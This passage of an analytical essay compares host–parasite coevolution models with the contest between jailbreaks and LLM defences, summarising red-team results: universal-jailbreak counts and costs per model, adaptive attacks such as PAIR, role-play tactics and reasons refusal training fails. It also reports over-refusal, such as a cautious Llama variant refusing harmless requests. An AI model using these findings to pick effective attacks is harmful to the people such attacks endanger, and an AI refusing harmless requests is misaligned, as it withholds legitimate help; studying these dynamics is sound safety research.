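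But chance can also keep a cycle going. Where the equations predict fading swings, random births and deaths keep pushing the populations away from the centre while the damping pulls them back. Schenk and colleagues found that in moderately large populations this combination gave persistent, irregular cycles, and that competition within a species postponed the loss of types. In the version of Kouyos and colleagues' model that updates in turn, a population of 10,000 hosts was still oscillating after 100,000 generations, although the same model without chance had settled. The swings were smaller in larger populations.

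A damped cycle persists best in populations of intermediate size, because a small population soon loses a type and a very large one stays close to an even split between types.

Mutation can bring back a type that was lost by chance, and that type then spreads if the other side has meanwhile adapted to the remaining type. But mutation also moves both populations towards an even split. If a fraction *μ* of each type's offspring are of the other type, mutation multiplies every deviation from that split by 1 − 2*μ* each generation. When hosts and parasites update in turn, nothing enlarges the swings to offset this, so any mutation damps the cycle. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand, small swings halve in about 350 generations.

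When hosts and parasites update together, a low mutation rate can keep the cycle going. For *s* = *t* = 0.5, the outward push near the centre is stronger than mutation's damping as long as *μ* is below about 2.6%. Near the edges, where one type is scarce, mutation keeps that type from disappearing. The populations also have no equilibrium away from the centre. If P is more common than p, selection reduces H, and mutation could offset this only if H were the rarer host. But then selection and mutation would both reduce P. So the populations keep moving, with both types of host and of parasite present.

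Schenk and colleagues tried five types on each side, with mutation between neighbouring types. Sometimes the types oscillated, and sometimes a single type took over almost completely until mutation brought the others back. In runs with twenty types and no mutation, the number of surviving types fell exponentially.

### Water fleas and parasites from pond mud

Watching several full cycles in nature would take decades, but the mud of a shallow pond in Heverlee, Belgium, holds dormant eggs of the water flea *Daphnia magna* and spores of its parasite *Pasteuria ramosa*, and both can survive for decades. Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, cut two sediment cores into slices two centimetres thick. Each slice covered about two to four years, or 10 to 20 generations of water fleas.

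They hatched the eggs, revived the parasites, and exposed the fleas from each slice to parasites from the slice below ("past"), the same slice ("contemporary") and the slice above ("future"). In an arms race on a single scale, future parasites should infect best, as later viruses do in some laboratory experiments with bacteria. If parasites instead adapt to whichever hosts are common, they should become worse at infecting older hosts as the hosts change, and future parasites need not do better.

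On average, past parasites infected 55% of the fleas, contemporary ones 65% and future ones 57%. Contemporary parasites infected a larger share than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and a larger share than future ones in 11 of 13. The overall effect of timing was only just statistically significant (*P* = 0.05), and the support came mainly from one of the two experiments. That experiment used three parasite samples per slice and found an effect of timing (*P* = 0.01), with contemporary parasites infecting a larger share than future ones in all seven comparisons. The other experiment used one sample per slice and found no consistent effect. The team suspected that a single sample could not represent such variable parasites.

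In the pond, parasites from the past and the future both did worse on average than contemporary ones. Hamilton and Zuk's two-type model would not quite produce this result. When it runs in a closed loop, the parasites lag a quarter of a cycle behind the hosts. Contemporary parasites land on their preferred host half the time on average, as in Seger and Hamilton's model. Parasites from slightly later do better than that, and those from equally far in the past do worse by the same amount. The past and future averages should therefore be on opposite sides of the contemporary average.

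Decaestecker and colleagues simulated a matching-alleles model with four variants instead of two. In this model too, parasites infected hosts best when they came from slightly in the future. But when they averaged the simulated infections over 11 generations, to imitate the mixing of generations within a slice, contemporary parasites did best, as in the experiment. Averaging over longer periods hid the pattern completely. This could help explain why an earlier study of the same two species, at another site with a different design and samples one year apart, found no sign of coevolution.

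The parasites also changed in one direction over time. More recent parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' reproduction more, although the share of fleas that parasites from the same slice of mud infected showed no trend. Infection and harm may depend on different genes, so the two species could have been cycling in one trait while the parasite gained an advantage in another.

The experiment shows parasites gaining an advantage over their current hosts and losing it within a few years, which is strong evidence for part of the cycle. To show a complete cycle, the team would have had to compare more distant slices, and they compared only neighbouring ones. If old host types come back, parasites from a full cycle earlier should infect present-day fleas well again.

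### Snails and sterilising worms

The pond study had no comparison group, because nobody could rerun the same years without the parasite. Koskella and Lively (2009) made that comparison in the laboratory, in *Evidence for Negative Frequency-Dependent Selection During Experimental Coevolution of a Freshwater Snail*. They let populations of a freshwater snail evolve with or without a trematode, a parasitic flatworm that sterilises the snails it infects. The snail genotype that was most common at the start declined only where the parasite was present. This genotype also became more susceptible to the parasites that had been coevolving with it. These results link the decline to the parasites and show that the parasites adapted to a common host.

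A longer study in the wild supports this. In *Host-Parasite Coevolution*, Dybdahl and Lively followed clones of the New Zealand snail *Potamopyrgus antipodarum* and its trematodes for five years, sampling the snails each summer. They reported that rare clones had an advantage and that selection lagged behind changes in the snail population, the two conditions required for the equations to overshoot.

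Both *Pasteuria* and the trematodes stop their hosts from reproducing. In MacPherson and Otto's analysis, harsh infections like these kept the cycles going, so the best evidence for cycles comes from the parasites most likely to produce them. Milder parasites may behave differently.

Studies that look for a cycle directly in the genes do not always find one either. The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do, just to keep up* (2019) described an experiment by Papkou and colleagues that tracked gene variants in replicate host populations, with and without a pathogen. Several sites in the host genome showed selection in the first half of the experiment, but none of them did in the second. This looks more like variants that began to spread and then stalled than like a cycle or an arms race. The experiment did not record the regular rise and fall that the two-type model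 produces, though it might have been too short to catch a reversal.

### What "never settles" requires

The cycle needs parasites that do well on some host types and badly on others, but each parasite type doesn't have to match exactly one host type. *Red Queen Dynamics with Non-Standard Fitness Interactions* (Engelstädter and Bonhoeffer, 2009) replaced the one-to-one matching rule with large numbers of random rules. Many of these still produced cycles if the interests of host and parasite were sufficiently opposed.

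*Pasteuria* seems to be specific in this way to certain types of *Daphnia*. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* argues that the outcome of infection in these species depends strongly on the pairing of host and parasite types and that resistance has no apparent cost, which fits the matching-alleles model. More recent experiments by Belyi and colleagues, which Graham and Chang van Oordt (2026) discuss in *Dynamism under the hood*, also found that each side's fitness depended on the pairing. Such specificity can preserve several types, but they might coexist in steady proportions without cycling.

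The cycle also continues only if both sides keep responding. If the hosts in the worked example could not evolve and stayed at 60% H, the odds of P would rise by a factor of 8/7 every generation. P would make up about 94% of the parasites after 20 generations, and nothing would cause it to decline.

*Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity* identifies fluctuating selection as the only kind of coevolution that can continue indefinitely in a constant environment, because costs and physical limits eventually stop an arms race. Fluctuating selection continues only if the response arrives late enough, or chance disturbs the populations often enough, to overcome any damping, and if neither side permanently loses a type.

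That last requirement is the easiest to meet without Hamilton and Zuk's mechanism. A steady supply of mutants or migrants can keep a population varied and changing even if old types never regain their advantage, but the variety would last only as long as new types kept arriving. To show that Hamilton and Zuk's mechanism is responsible, an observer would have to see a type decline because it had become common, and later recover because the other side had stopped defending against it or exploiting it. None of the studies of water fleas or snails described here followed a single type through both the decline and the recovery.

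## What corresponds to what, and which attacks defeat which defences

Anyone looking for that kind of decline and recovery among jailbreaks first has to decide what counts as a host, a parasite and a generation.

| In the biological model | Closest counterpart | Where the comparison fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host individual | One running copy of a model, with the filters around it | The developer can change every copy at once |
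| Host type | A version of the defence | A single developer may have only one version in service |
| Parasite type | A kind of jailbreak | Attackers can combine kinds and redesign them on purpose |
| Reproduction | Attackers reuse a jailbreak; a developer installs a defence on more copies | Defences do not breed, and resisting attacks does not by itself multiply them |
| Inheritance | A new model keeps some of its predecessor's training and filters; attackers pass jailbreaks on | Attackers copy freely from strangers |
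| Generation time | The time to try and share an attack; the time between updates to a defence | Neither is fixed, and either side can speed up |
| Fitness | How widely attackers use a jailbreak; how long a developer keeps a defence | A successful jailbreak harms other people, not the model |
| Cost of resistance | Over-refusal, and the expense of running filters | Engineers may be able to cut the cost without losing resistance |
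| Mate choice | None | |

As the last row shows, half of the 1982 paper has no equivalent in the contest over jailbreaks. Nothing in that contest resembles a female comparing males, so the predictions about plumage and song don't apply. Only the underlying cycle of host and parasite types might apply.

Fitness is hard to map onto jailbreaks because an infected water flea leaves fewer offspring whether or not anybody notices the infection, while a model that helps someone with a cyberattack loses nothing. The model's defence changes only if the developer finds out, cares, and knows how to fix it. In the cycle equations, *s* is the fraction of fitness that an infected host loses, and it could be close to zero for a developer who isn't looking for jailbreaks.

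The equations also assume that the share of H hosts changes gradually, whereas a developer that replaces defence H with defence h takes that share from 100% to zero in one update. A cycle is still possible. Suppose the odds that an attack uses the jailbreak that beats the current defence double every round, and the developer switches defences once that jailbreak makes up 80% of attacks. While H is in service, the share of P attacks rises from 20% to 80% in four rounds. While h is in service, it falls back to 20% in another four, and the pattern repeats every eight rounds. But this cycle requires the developer to return to H, which it dropped because attackers had beaten it. If the developer brings in a third defence instead, and then a fourth, attackers have no particular reason to return to the old jailbreaks.

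Farmers face the same problem when they plant a new disease-resistant variety across a whole region. Disease falls, but then a strain appears that can infect the new variety, and breeders have to supply another.

Several types of defence do coexist in the market as a whole, where attackers can choose among models from different developers. Even there, a well-defended model probably gains customers mostly for reasons other than its defences.

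Copying between attackers also differs from parasite inheritance. For the FAR.AI tests reported in *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of their building blocks from published papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They seldom reused an attack word for word, because developers patch exact versions that circulate widely. Instead they built new attacks around the same mechanisms. Free copying speeds up the attackers' side and removes one way for a cycle to end. A small parasite population can lose a rare type by chance, but a jailbreak unused for a year may still be on file somewhere.

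### Two rules for who infects whom

Hamilton and Zuk's cycle relies on the matching-alleles rule:

| | H host | h host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P parasite | infects | fails |
| p parasite | fails | infects |

Plant pathologists, working on crop diseases, arrived at the gene-for-gene rule:

| | Susceptible host | Resistant host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow parasite | infects | fails |
| Broad parasite | infects | infects |

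Biologists call the gene-for-gene pattern nested, because the broad parasite can infect every host that the narrow one can. Likewise, a resistant host never catches an infection that a susceptible one would avoid. If resistance and breadth don't reduce fitness in other ways, neither ever becomes a disadvantage, and the types that lack them cannot become common again once they are rare.

Costs can create a way back. Let infection reduce a host's fitness by a fraction *s*, resistance reduce it by *c*, and breadth reduce a parasite's fitness by *k*. Write *r* for the share of hosts that are resistant and *b* for the share of parasites that are broad. In a simple version of the model, the average fitnesses are:

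| Type | Average fitness |
| --- | --- |
| Susceptible hosts | 1 − *s* |
| Resistant hosts | (1 − *c*)(1 − *sb*) |
| Narrow parasites | 1 − *r* |
| Broad parasites | 1 − *k* |

The two kinds of host do equally well when

*b* = (*s* − *c*) / (*s*(1 − *c*)),

and the two kinds of parasite do equally well when *r* = *k*. With *s* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.25, the balance is at 89% broad parasites and 25% resistant hosts. When more than 89% of parasites are broad, resistance stops too few infections to be worth its cost, so susceptible hosts spread. Once susceptible hosts exceed 75%, breadth is no longer worth its cost either, and narrow parasites spread. Resistance then pays again, and after it breadth. Whether the populations keep circling or settle at the balance depends on timing and damping, as in the two-type model.

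The loop breaks if either *c* or *k* is zero. If *c* is zero, the hosts' balance point is at 100% broad parasites, so resistance never becomes a disadvantage. If *k* is zero, breadth never becomes a disadvantage for the parasites.

Agrawal and Lively (2002), in *Infection genetics*, treated the two rules as ends of a single scale. In their simulations, hosts and parasites each had two genes, and a number *a* set how well a broad parasite could exploit hosts it did not exactly match. Under the matching rule (*a* = 0) it could not infect them at all, and under the gene-for-gene rule (*a* = 1) it infected them as well as any others. Agrawal and Lively ran each simulation for 4,000 generations, then measured how much the host genes fluctuated over the next 1,000.

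Without costs, the cycle disappeared at *a* = 1, but even a slight shift towards the matching rule restored it. Halfway along the scale, the genes fluctuated slightly more than under pure matching. With costs on both sides, the genes also cycled under the pure gene-for-gene rule, but each cycle took roughly twice as long. Some experiments had measured such costs, but many others had tested for them and found none, so it was unclear whether they were common.

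Engelstadter found few lasting cycles when one gene controls resistance but many when two genes do, including under rules that match neither table. So jailbreaks and defences could cycle even if they don't pair off neatly. But if one attack or one defence is best against everything even after its costs, nothing brings back the other types on that side.

### When an arms race slows down

Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch a contest develop. In many early experiments, largely on *E. coli*, the bacteria altered the surface molecule that the phage attaches to, the phage sometimes evolved to infect them anyway, and then a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not overcome. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that these contests lasted only half a round to a round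 and a half, where a full round means new resistance followed by new infectivity.

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2 coevolve for longer. In short experiments they run an arms race, with bacteria resisting a widening range of phages and phages infecting a widening range of bacteria. To see how this changes over time, Hall, Scanlan and colleagues (2011), in *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection*, combined measurements of infection and resistance with sequences of the phage's tail-fibre gene, which is thought to affect what it can infect. They found that the arms race slowed, while selection on individual genotypes kept fluctuating and became increasingly important to the bacteria's resistance and the phages' infectivity.

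*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* gives a reason to doubt that a shortage of useful mutations caused the slowdown. Some of the populations already contained phages that could infect every bacterium tested, or bacteria that could resist every phage, yet these generalists did not take over, and average infectivity and resistance levelled off at intermediate values. Hall and colleagues attributed this to a rising fitness penalty for being a generalist, which fits the version of the gene-for-gene model that includes such penalties. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, a later review, describes the same shift in a sixty-round study of this bacterium and phage.

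Whether hosts and parasites show an arms race or fluctuating selection also depends on their environment. In soil, where nutrients are scarcer than in laboratory broth or agar, the same bacterium and phage showed fluctuating selection instead of an arms race, probably because resistance and infectivity reduce fitness more there. *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* reports a consistent experimental result. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* describes fluctuating selection outdoors, on horse chestnut leaves, where phages infected bacteria from the recent past best and did worse on bacteria from four months earlier. In a pure arms race, the older bacteria should have been at least as easy to infect.

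If jailbreaks followed the same course, newer attacks would at first beat every defence that older ones could, then stop beating additional ones as the drawbacks of a broader range became too great. A single round of testing can show the infection table at only one stage of that course.

### FAR.AI's results as an infection table

Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, and the other 44 add pressure, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assembled another 500 by hand. All 1,500 were fixed in advance, and the team left out adaptive attacks, which would have cost far more to run.

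Each attack went through up to three rounds against each model, with separate results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber harm. In each area, the first round had 8 requests, and an attack that succeeded on half of them moved on to a second round of 24. If it succeeded on half of those, it was tested on the full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and area.

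| Model | Universal in at least one area, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal in at least one area, of 500 hand-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

A hand-built attack thus had a 77% chance of being universal in at least one area against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% for a random one. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer had found better ways of using the same weak points, as hand-built attacks did well where random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the ten combinations of model and area.

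*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, said that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area. The technical report contradicts this, giving $58 as the estimated cost of an attack that is universal in at least one area and reporting that no attack was universal in biology against any of the four models.

The biology result may be partly due to grading errors. Other language models graded the answers, and when people checked 600 of them, they found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, which is below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. Attacks could still reach that threshold, since the team recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version.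 But some attacks that the newer models appear to resist may have worked.

The zeros for the two strongest models do not rule out rare weaknesses. If three in every thousand random attacks had been universal, a sample of 1,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one, but it could easily have missed much rarer ones. FAR.AI's lower bound on cost is based on this kind of calculation.

### Nested or matched?

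The table looks nested, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, so no attack could be universal against either of them while failing against a weaker model. A matching rule would produce the same table if the sample lacked the attacks that suit those two models. Only the results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro can help distinguish the rules, through the number of attacks that beat Gemini but not Grok.

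The totals only partly show how far the attacks that beat Grok and Gemini overlap. Of the same 500 hand-built attacks, 385 beat Grok and 231 beat Gemini. Those add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have beaten both, though not necessarily in the same area of harm. Between 0 and 115 beat Gemini alone. That number would be 0 if every attack that beat Gemini also beat Grok, and about 53 if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. The totals for the random attacks narrow the overlap even less, because all 18 that beat Gemini, or none of them, could be among the 63 that beat Grok.

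Timm and colleagues give examples of individual building blocks that raised the success rate across models and areas, and of others that helped in some combinations but not in others. In Grok, resistance in one area did not bring resistance in the rest. The newer version had none of the ten biology jailbreaks found against its predecessor, but it had as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more, in the other four areas.

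A larger comparison contains more exceptions to nesting. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on resistance to three kinds of attack: direct jailbreaks, ciphers, and an adaptive method called PAIR, in which another model rewrites the attack after each refusal. Thirteen of its models form 78 pairs. In 52 pairs, one model scores higher on all three kinds of attack, as nesting requires. In the other 26, each model scores higher on at least one kind, although in only 10 of these does each lead the other somewhere by at least five points. For example, Claude-3.5 scores 41 against PAIR and Grok 4 only 23, but Grok 4 scores almost 100 against ciphers and Claude-3.5 only 72.

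Crossed rankings like these show that defenders have different strengths, but they give attackers no reason to change methods. PAIR was the most successful of the three attacks against 12 of the 13 models and nearly tied with ciphers on the last, so an attacker who cared only about success would always use it. In that respect PAIR resembles the broad parasite of the gene-for-gene rule. Attackers have a reason to use the narrower attacks only because PAIR is more expensive.

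Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found a similar order among attacks on three Claude models. An adaptive search succeeded more often than one-shot persuasion against all three. Franco tried fixed disguises on two of the models, and they almost never worked. Under both search and persuasion, Fable 5 was the most resistant, followed by Opus 4.8 and then Fable 5.1, although Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1. Franco got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 2.7% of these attempts. That is compatible with FAR.AI's zero, because Franco counted every success, whereas FAR.AI looked for one fixed attack that worked on most requests.

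When Franco sorted the same results by the kind of harm requested, they were no longer nested. Cybersecurity attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.3% against Fable 5, but Fable 5 was the worst of the three models on misinformation. This specificity differs from the kind Hamilton and Zuk described. Someone who wants ransomware gains nothing by asking for misinformation instead, so they have a reason to change models but not to change attacks.

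Four models are too few to establish an infection rule. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. In the chemical test, a single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking through on Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. These averages can rank the models, but they don't show whether the attacks that beat one also beat the other. To find that out, researchers would need a result for each attack on each model.

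They would also have to allow for relatedness, which distorted the early comparisons of birds. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. The attack could be broad, but the new model could equally have inherited its predecessor's weakness. The 116 or more attacks that beat both Grok and Gemini are better evidence of breadth, because the two models come from different companies. Even so, companies may train their models on similar text with similar methods, and so leave similar gaps.

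Overall, the evidence fits a point between the two rules, closer to gene-for-gene at least for kinds of attack. If so, a lasting cycle would probably depend heavily on the disadvantages that attacks and defences carry.

### Over-refusal as the cost of resistance

Attackers who want breadth have to spend time and money on adaptive searches. Timm and colleagues judged such searches practical for a handful of requests but prohibitive across their whole test. Franco found that they took less time and money than this suggests, since most of the successful ones needed only a step or two.

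For developers, the main drawback is over-refusal, which FAR.AI's leaderboard does not measure. All 360 of its test requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. It combines four public evaluations with a test of whether refusals hold up under attack.

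FAR.AI's results offer a clue about where defences might harm legitimate use. When the team sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, all four companies' systems blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model began to answer. Biology was also the only area with no universal jailbreaks. The defence here may resemble a bacterium altering the molecule a phage attaches to, which can stop the phage but may also impair the molecule's function. A filter that flags biology in general would turn away legitimate biologists, but blocking rates for harmful requests don't measure how often that happens.

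A model can resist universal jailbreaks without heavy blocking by its outer layer. No universal jailbreak worked on either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5's outer layer stopped every unmodified request in all five areas, while GPT-5.6 Sol's stopped fewer than 20% of those about chemical, nuclear or explosive harm and left the rest mostly to the model's own refusals.

Some apparent resistance may come mostly from answering less often. In Franco's study, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search worked about equally well on both, succeeding 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Persuasion still worked much less often on Fable 5, so that part of its advantage has another cause. All of Franco's requests were harmful, so not replying was acceptable. The same caution would be a drawback only if it extended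 to harmless requests, as it did when a new filter on Fable 5 flagged some legitimate requests, according to the security company F5 (2026).

In the gene-for-gene equations, a developer gains by dropping a defence only when the share of attacks that can get past it exceeds (*s* − *c*)/(*s*(1 − *c*)), where *s* is the fraction of value lost to a jailbreak and *c* is the fraction lost to over-refusal. When *s* is again 0.5, the developer loses half of whatever it values to a jailbreak. If it loses 1% to over-refusal, it should keep the defence until 99% of attacks can beat it. If it loses 20%, the threshold falls to 75%. A developer that loses little to misuse would drop the defence sooner. With *s* at 0.05 and *c* at 0.02, the threshold is 61%.

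These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defence with few drawbacks makes a cycle less likely. Narrow attacks recover only when developers remove the defences that stop them, and developers rarely have reason to remove a defence like this. Engineers can also try to make a filter more accurate, so that it blocks the same attacks and turns away fewer legitimate users, whereas a water flea cannot redesign its resistance. Each improvement in accuracy raises the threshold and makes old jailbreaks less likely to become useful again.

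## Attack variety when the defence does not change

If a developer neither adds nor removes defences, attackers face a host that cannot evolve. The two-type model can represent this by fixing the share of H hosts, say at 100%, and letting only the parasites change. P parasites then have a fitness of 1, because every host suits them, and p parasites have a fitness of 1 − *t*. The ratio of P to p parasites grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*) each generation. With *t* = 0.5 the ratio doubles, so P goes from 1% of the parasites to 56% after seven generations and to more than 99% after 14.

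Nothing in the equations then brings p back, because the h hosts it needs never return. Hamilton and Zuk's mechanism therefore predicts that one kind of attack will take over against an unchanging defence, although both kinds can persist for a while. Someone who sampled the parasites in generation 7 would find the two types almost evenly mixed and could easily mistake the takeover for coexistence.

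The takeover lasts longer when the losing type does only slightly worse. If *t* is only 0.02, P takes 455 generations to go from 1% to 99%, and if the two types do equally well, selection never removes either. A fixed mixture of hosts, such as the earlier example with 60% H hosts, also slows the takeover but rarely prevents it. Mutation can keep the losing type at a low level. With only H hosts and *t* = 0.5, if 1% of each type's offspring are of the other type, p settles at about 2% of the parasites.

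### Viruses with a constant host

Paterson and colleagues (2010), in *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, held the host fixed in one of two laboratory treatments. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and the phage Φ2, the pair whose arms race slows over time. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes both treatments. In one, the researchers purified the phage at each transfer and gave it ancestral bacteria from frozen stocks, so only the phage could evolve. In the other, they moved 1% of the whole culture to a new flask every 48 hours, and both species evolved.

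The phage's genome changed significantly faster when the bacteria were evolving too, and the genes that changed fastest were those involved in infecting the host. In *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ* (2011), another phage accumulated mutations 3.4 times as fast alongside evolving *E. coli* as without a coevolving host. This is roughly what one would expect if a parasite runs out of improvements once it has adapted to a host that stays the same.

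But fast evolution need not produce variety, because in an arms race each improvement can replace the last one. *The Evolution of Specificity in Evolving and Coevolving Antagonistic Interactions* (2008) addresses variety more directly because it examined individual phages within a population. Coevolution produced a mixture of generalists, which could infect many bacteria, and specialists, which could infect few. The generalists' wider range came with a disadvantage, which may be why they did not replace the specialists.

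Researchers have also kept hosts constant for practical reasons. Vaccine developers, for example, use serial passage, in which they repeatedly transfer a parasite through hosts of one kind. Ebert (1998), in *Experimental evolution of parasites*, found that the parasite generally becomes more harmful to the new host and loses its ability to harm the old one. Ebert attributed the first change to competition between parasites inside the host and thought the second reflected a trade-off between doing well on different hosts. Serial passage thus produces specialists, as the matching-alleles model would predict.

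Keeping a host constant is difficult. The phage λ can enter *E. coli* through either of two surface proteins, LamB and OmpF. In an earlier experiment, λ split into two specialists when researchers gave it two bacterial strains, each with only one of the proteins. De La Fuente, Lahoud and Meyer (2024), in *Cryptic host phenotypic heterogeneity drives diversification of bacteriophage λ*, repeated the experiment with a control group in which every cell came from a single strain that could make both. They expected one type of phage to take over there.

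The researchers ran six flasks for 35 eight-hour cycles, supplying fresh bacteria each time, and phages with different preferences for the proteins LamB and OmpF appeared in every flask. Of the 69 phages sampled from the last ten cycles, only 13 had no clear preference, and 15 preferred one protein as strongly as the scale could measure. The researchers then took a LamB specialist and an OmpF specialist from the same flask and mixed them in different proportions. In all three trials, each specialist did better when it was rare, which is negative frequency-dependent selection, even though the host was supposed to be uniform.

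The host bacteria did vary. Their production of the two proteins rose and fell within a single eight-hour cycle. They also evolved, with a mutation that probably reduces OmpF present in 10 to 18% of them after six hours and in 56 to 65% after eight. Because the mutation only became more common, whereas protein production rose and fell, the researchers concluded that differences between genetically identical cells must also have contributed to the changes in production.

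This experiment doesn't support the prediction of lasting variety among jailbreaks against a fixed defence, because a jailbreak, unlike a phage, doesn't use up its target. A phage destroys the cell it infects, so a common specialist can use up the cells that suit it and leave the others to its rival. A common jailbreak gives a rare one no such advantage.

### Attackers trained against a fixed model

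*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent of Paterson's experiment for language models. An attacking model rewrites a request, a defending model answers it, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal. The attacker then gets a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Some requests are harmless, and the attacker tries to make them look suspicious, which discourages over-refusal.

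In one version of the experiment, the defender never changed. In the other, a single model played both attacker and defender and improved at both, a form of co-training. Liu and colleagues sampled about 250 attacks from each version near the end of training and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assign each attack to one of the 35 tactics in WildTeaming, a published catalogue.

| | Fixed defender | Co-trained defender |
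| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy of the tactics, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Entropy measures how evenly the attacks are spread across tactics. It is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of tactic *i*. The effective number of tactics is 2^*H*, so five equally common tactics would give a value of five. Of the 248 attacks against the fixed defender, 214 embedded the request in a detailed narrative, while three tactics each made up between 24 and 30% of the attacks against the co-trained defender. The co-trained attacks were also 17.8% more diverse by a separate measure based on the meaning of the text.

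The attacks on the fixed defender also grew steadily less diverse during training, much as P replaces p when the hosts are all H. But there are several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. Training rewarded success and not variety, so the attacker facing the fixed defender gained nothing by keeping a second tactic once it had a good one. Human attackers working separately would probably narrow their methods more slowly. The attacker also became much worse at preserving the intent of the original request, so some of the narrowing may have come from earning rewards without doing the task properly. When Liu and colleagues looked only at the harmless requests, the gap was also much smaller, with entropies corresponding to 3.3 effective tactics against the fixed defender and 4.9 with co-training.

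A changing defender does not guarantee variety either. In most of the experiments, the attacker and the defender could both reason privately before answering. When Liu and colleagues removed that step from co-training, the attacks were less diverse than those trained against the fixed defender. This result suggests that coevolution needs at least one other part of the training to produce the extra variety, although Liu and colleagues attribute the variety to coevolution itself and not to any particular part of the training.

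Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* that once attackers can reliably jailbreak a fixed model, they have little incentive to look for other strategies. Their attacking model began with strategies taken from ten research papers, including ciphers, computer code, emoji, pictures made of text characters, and persuasion. It then practised on a hardened model that stayed frozen until the attacker's training round ended. More than half of the successful strategies belonged to one category, fiction and role-play. This category did not displace all the others, but the attacker had at most five rounds of practice, and the researchers stopped it early if it succeeded on 95% of its goals.

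The attacks also worked on a second hardened model that had not been used for practice. Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 57% on that model, compared with 73% on the practice model. Ebert's parasites generally became harmless to their former hosts as they adapted to new ones, whereas these attacks seem to have lost only some of their effectiveness.

### Why many kinds of attack work anyway

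In both studies, attackers who practised on a fixed target concentrated on one kind of attack, but people outside the laboratory keep using many kinds. The most likely explanation starts with how many attacks a defence fails to stop.

There are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sequences from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most are gibberish, but the number of sensible ways to make a harmful request is still far larger than any set of training examples. WildJailbreak, a public safety-training dataset, has 262,000 examples. Refusal training works only if the model generalises from such examples to inputs that differ from them.

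*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a now standard account of why this extension fails, based on two problems. The first is competing objectives. Developers also train a model to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and an attacker can set these goals against refusal. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to handle many languages, formats and styles in its initial training, but refusal training covers only some of them, so the model can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. An attacker can exploit each problem in many ways, which is why one weakness in training can allow dozens of different-looking jailbreaks.

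Liu and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse plain harmful requests can still answer many disguised ones. On one test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had already had refusal training, gave harmful answers to 2.7% of plain harmful requests and 30.3% of disguised ones. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the figure was 86.4%. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, more training on a fixed set of requests reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 2.2% to 0.6%, but harmful answers to WildJailbreak's disguised requests fell only from 74.2% to 51.4%. Models of this kind had soon reached near-perfect scores during training.

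Making a model refuse more requests is not enough to close the gaps. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that another team's method had made much more cautious. It answered only 0.4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 92.4% for the original version, yet it still gave harmful answers to 13.8% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. A model can therefore refuse too many harmless requests and still be jailbroken, possibly because it responds to how a request sounds rather than to what it would accomplish.

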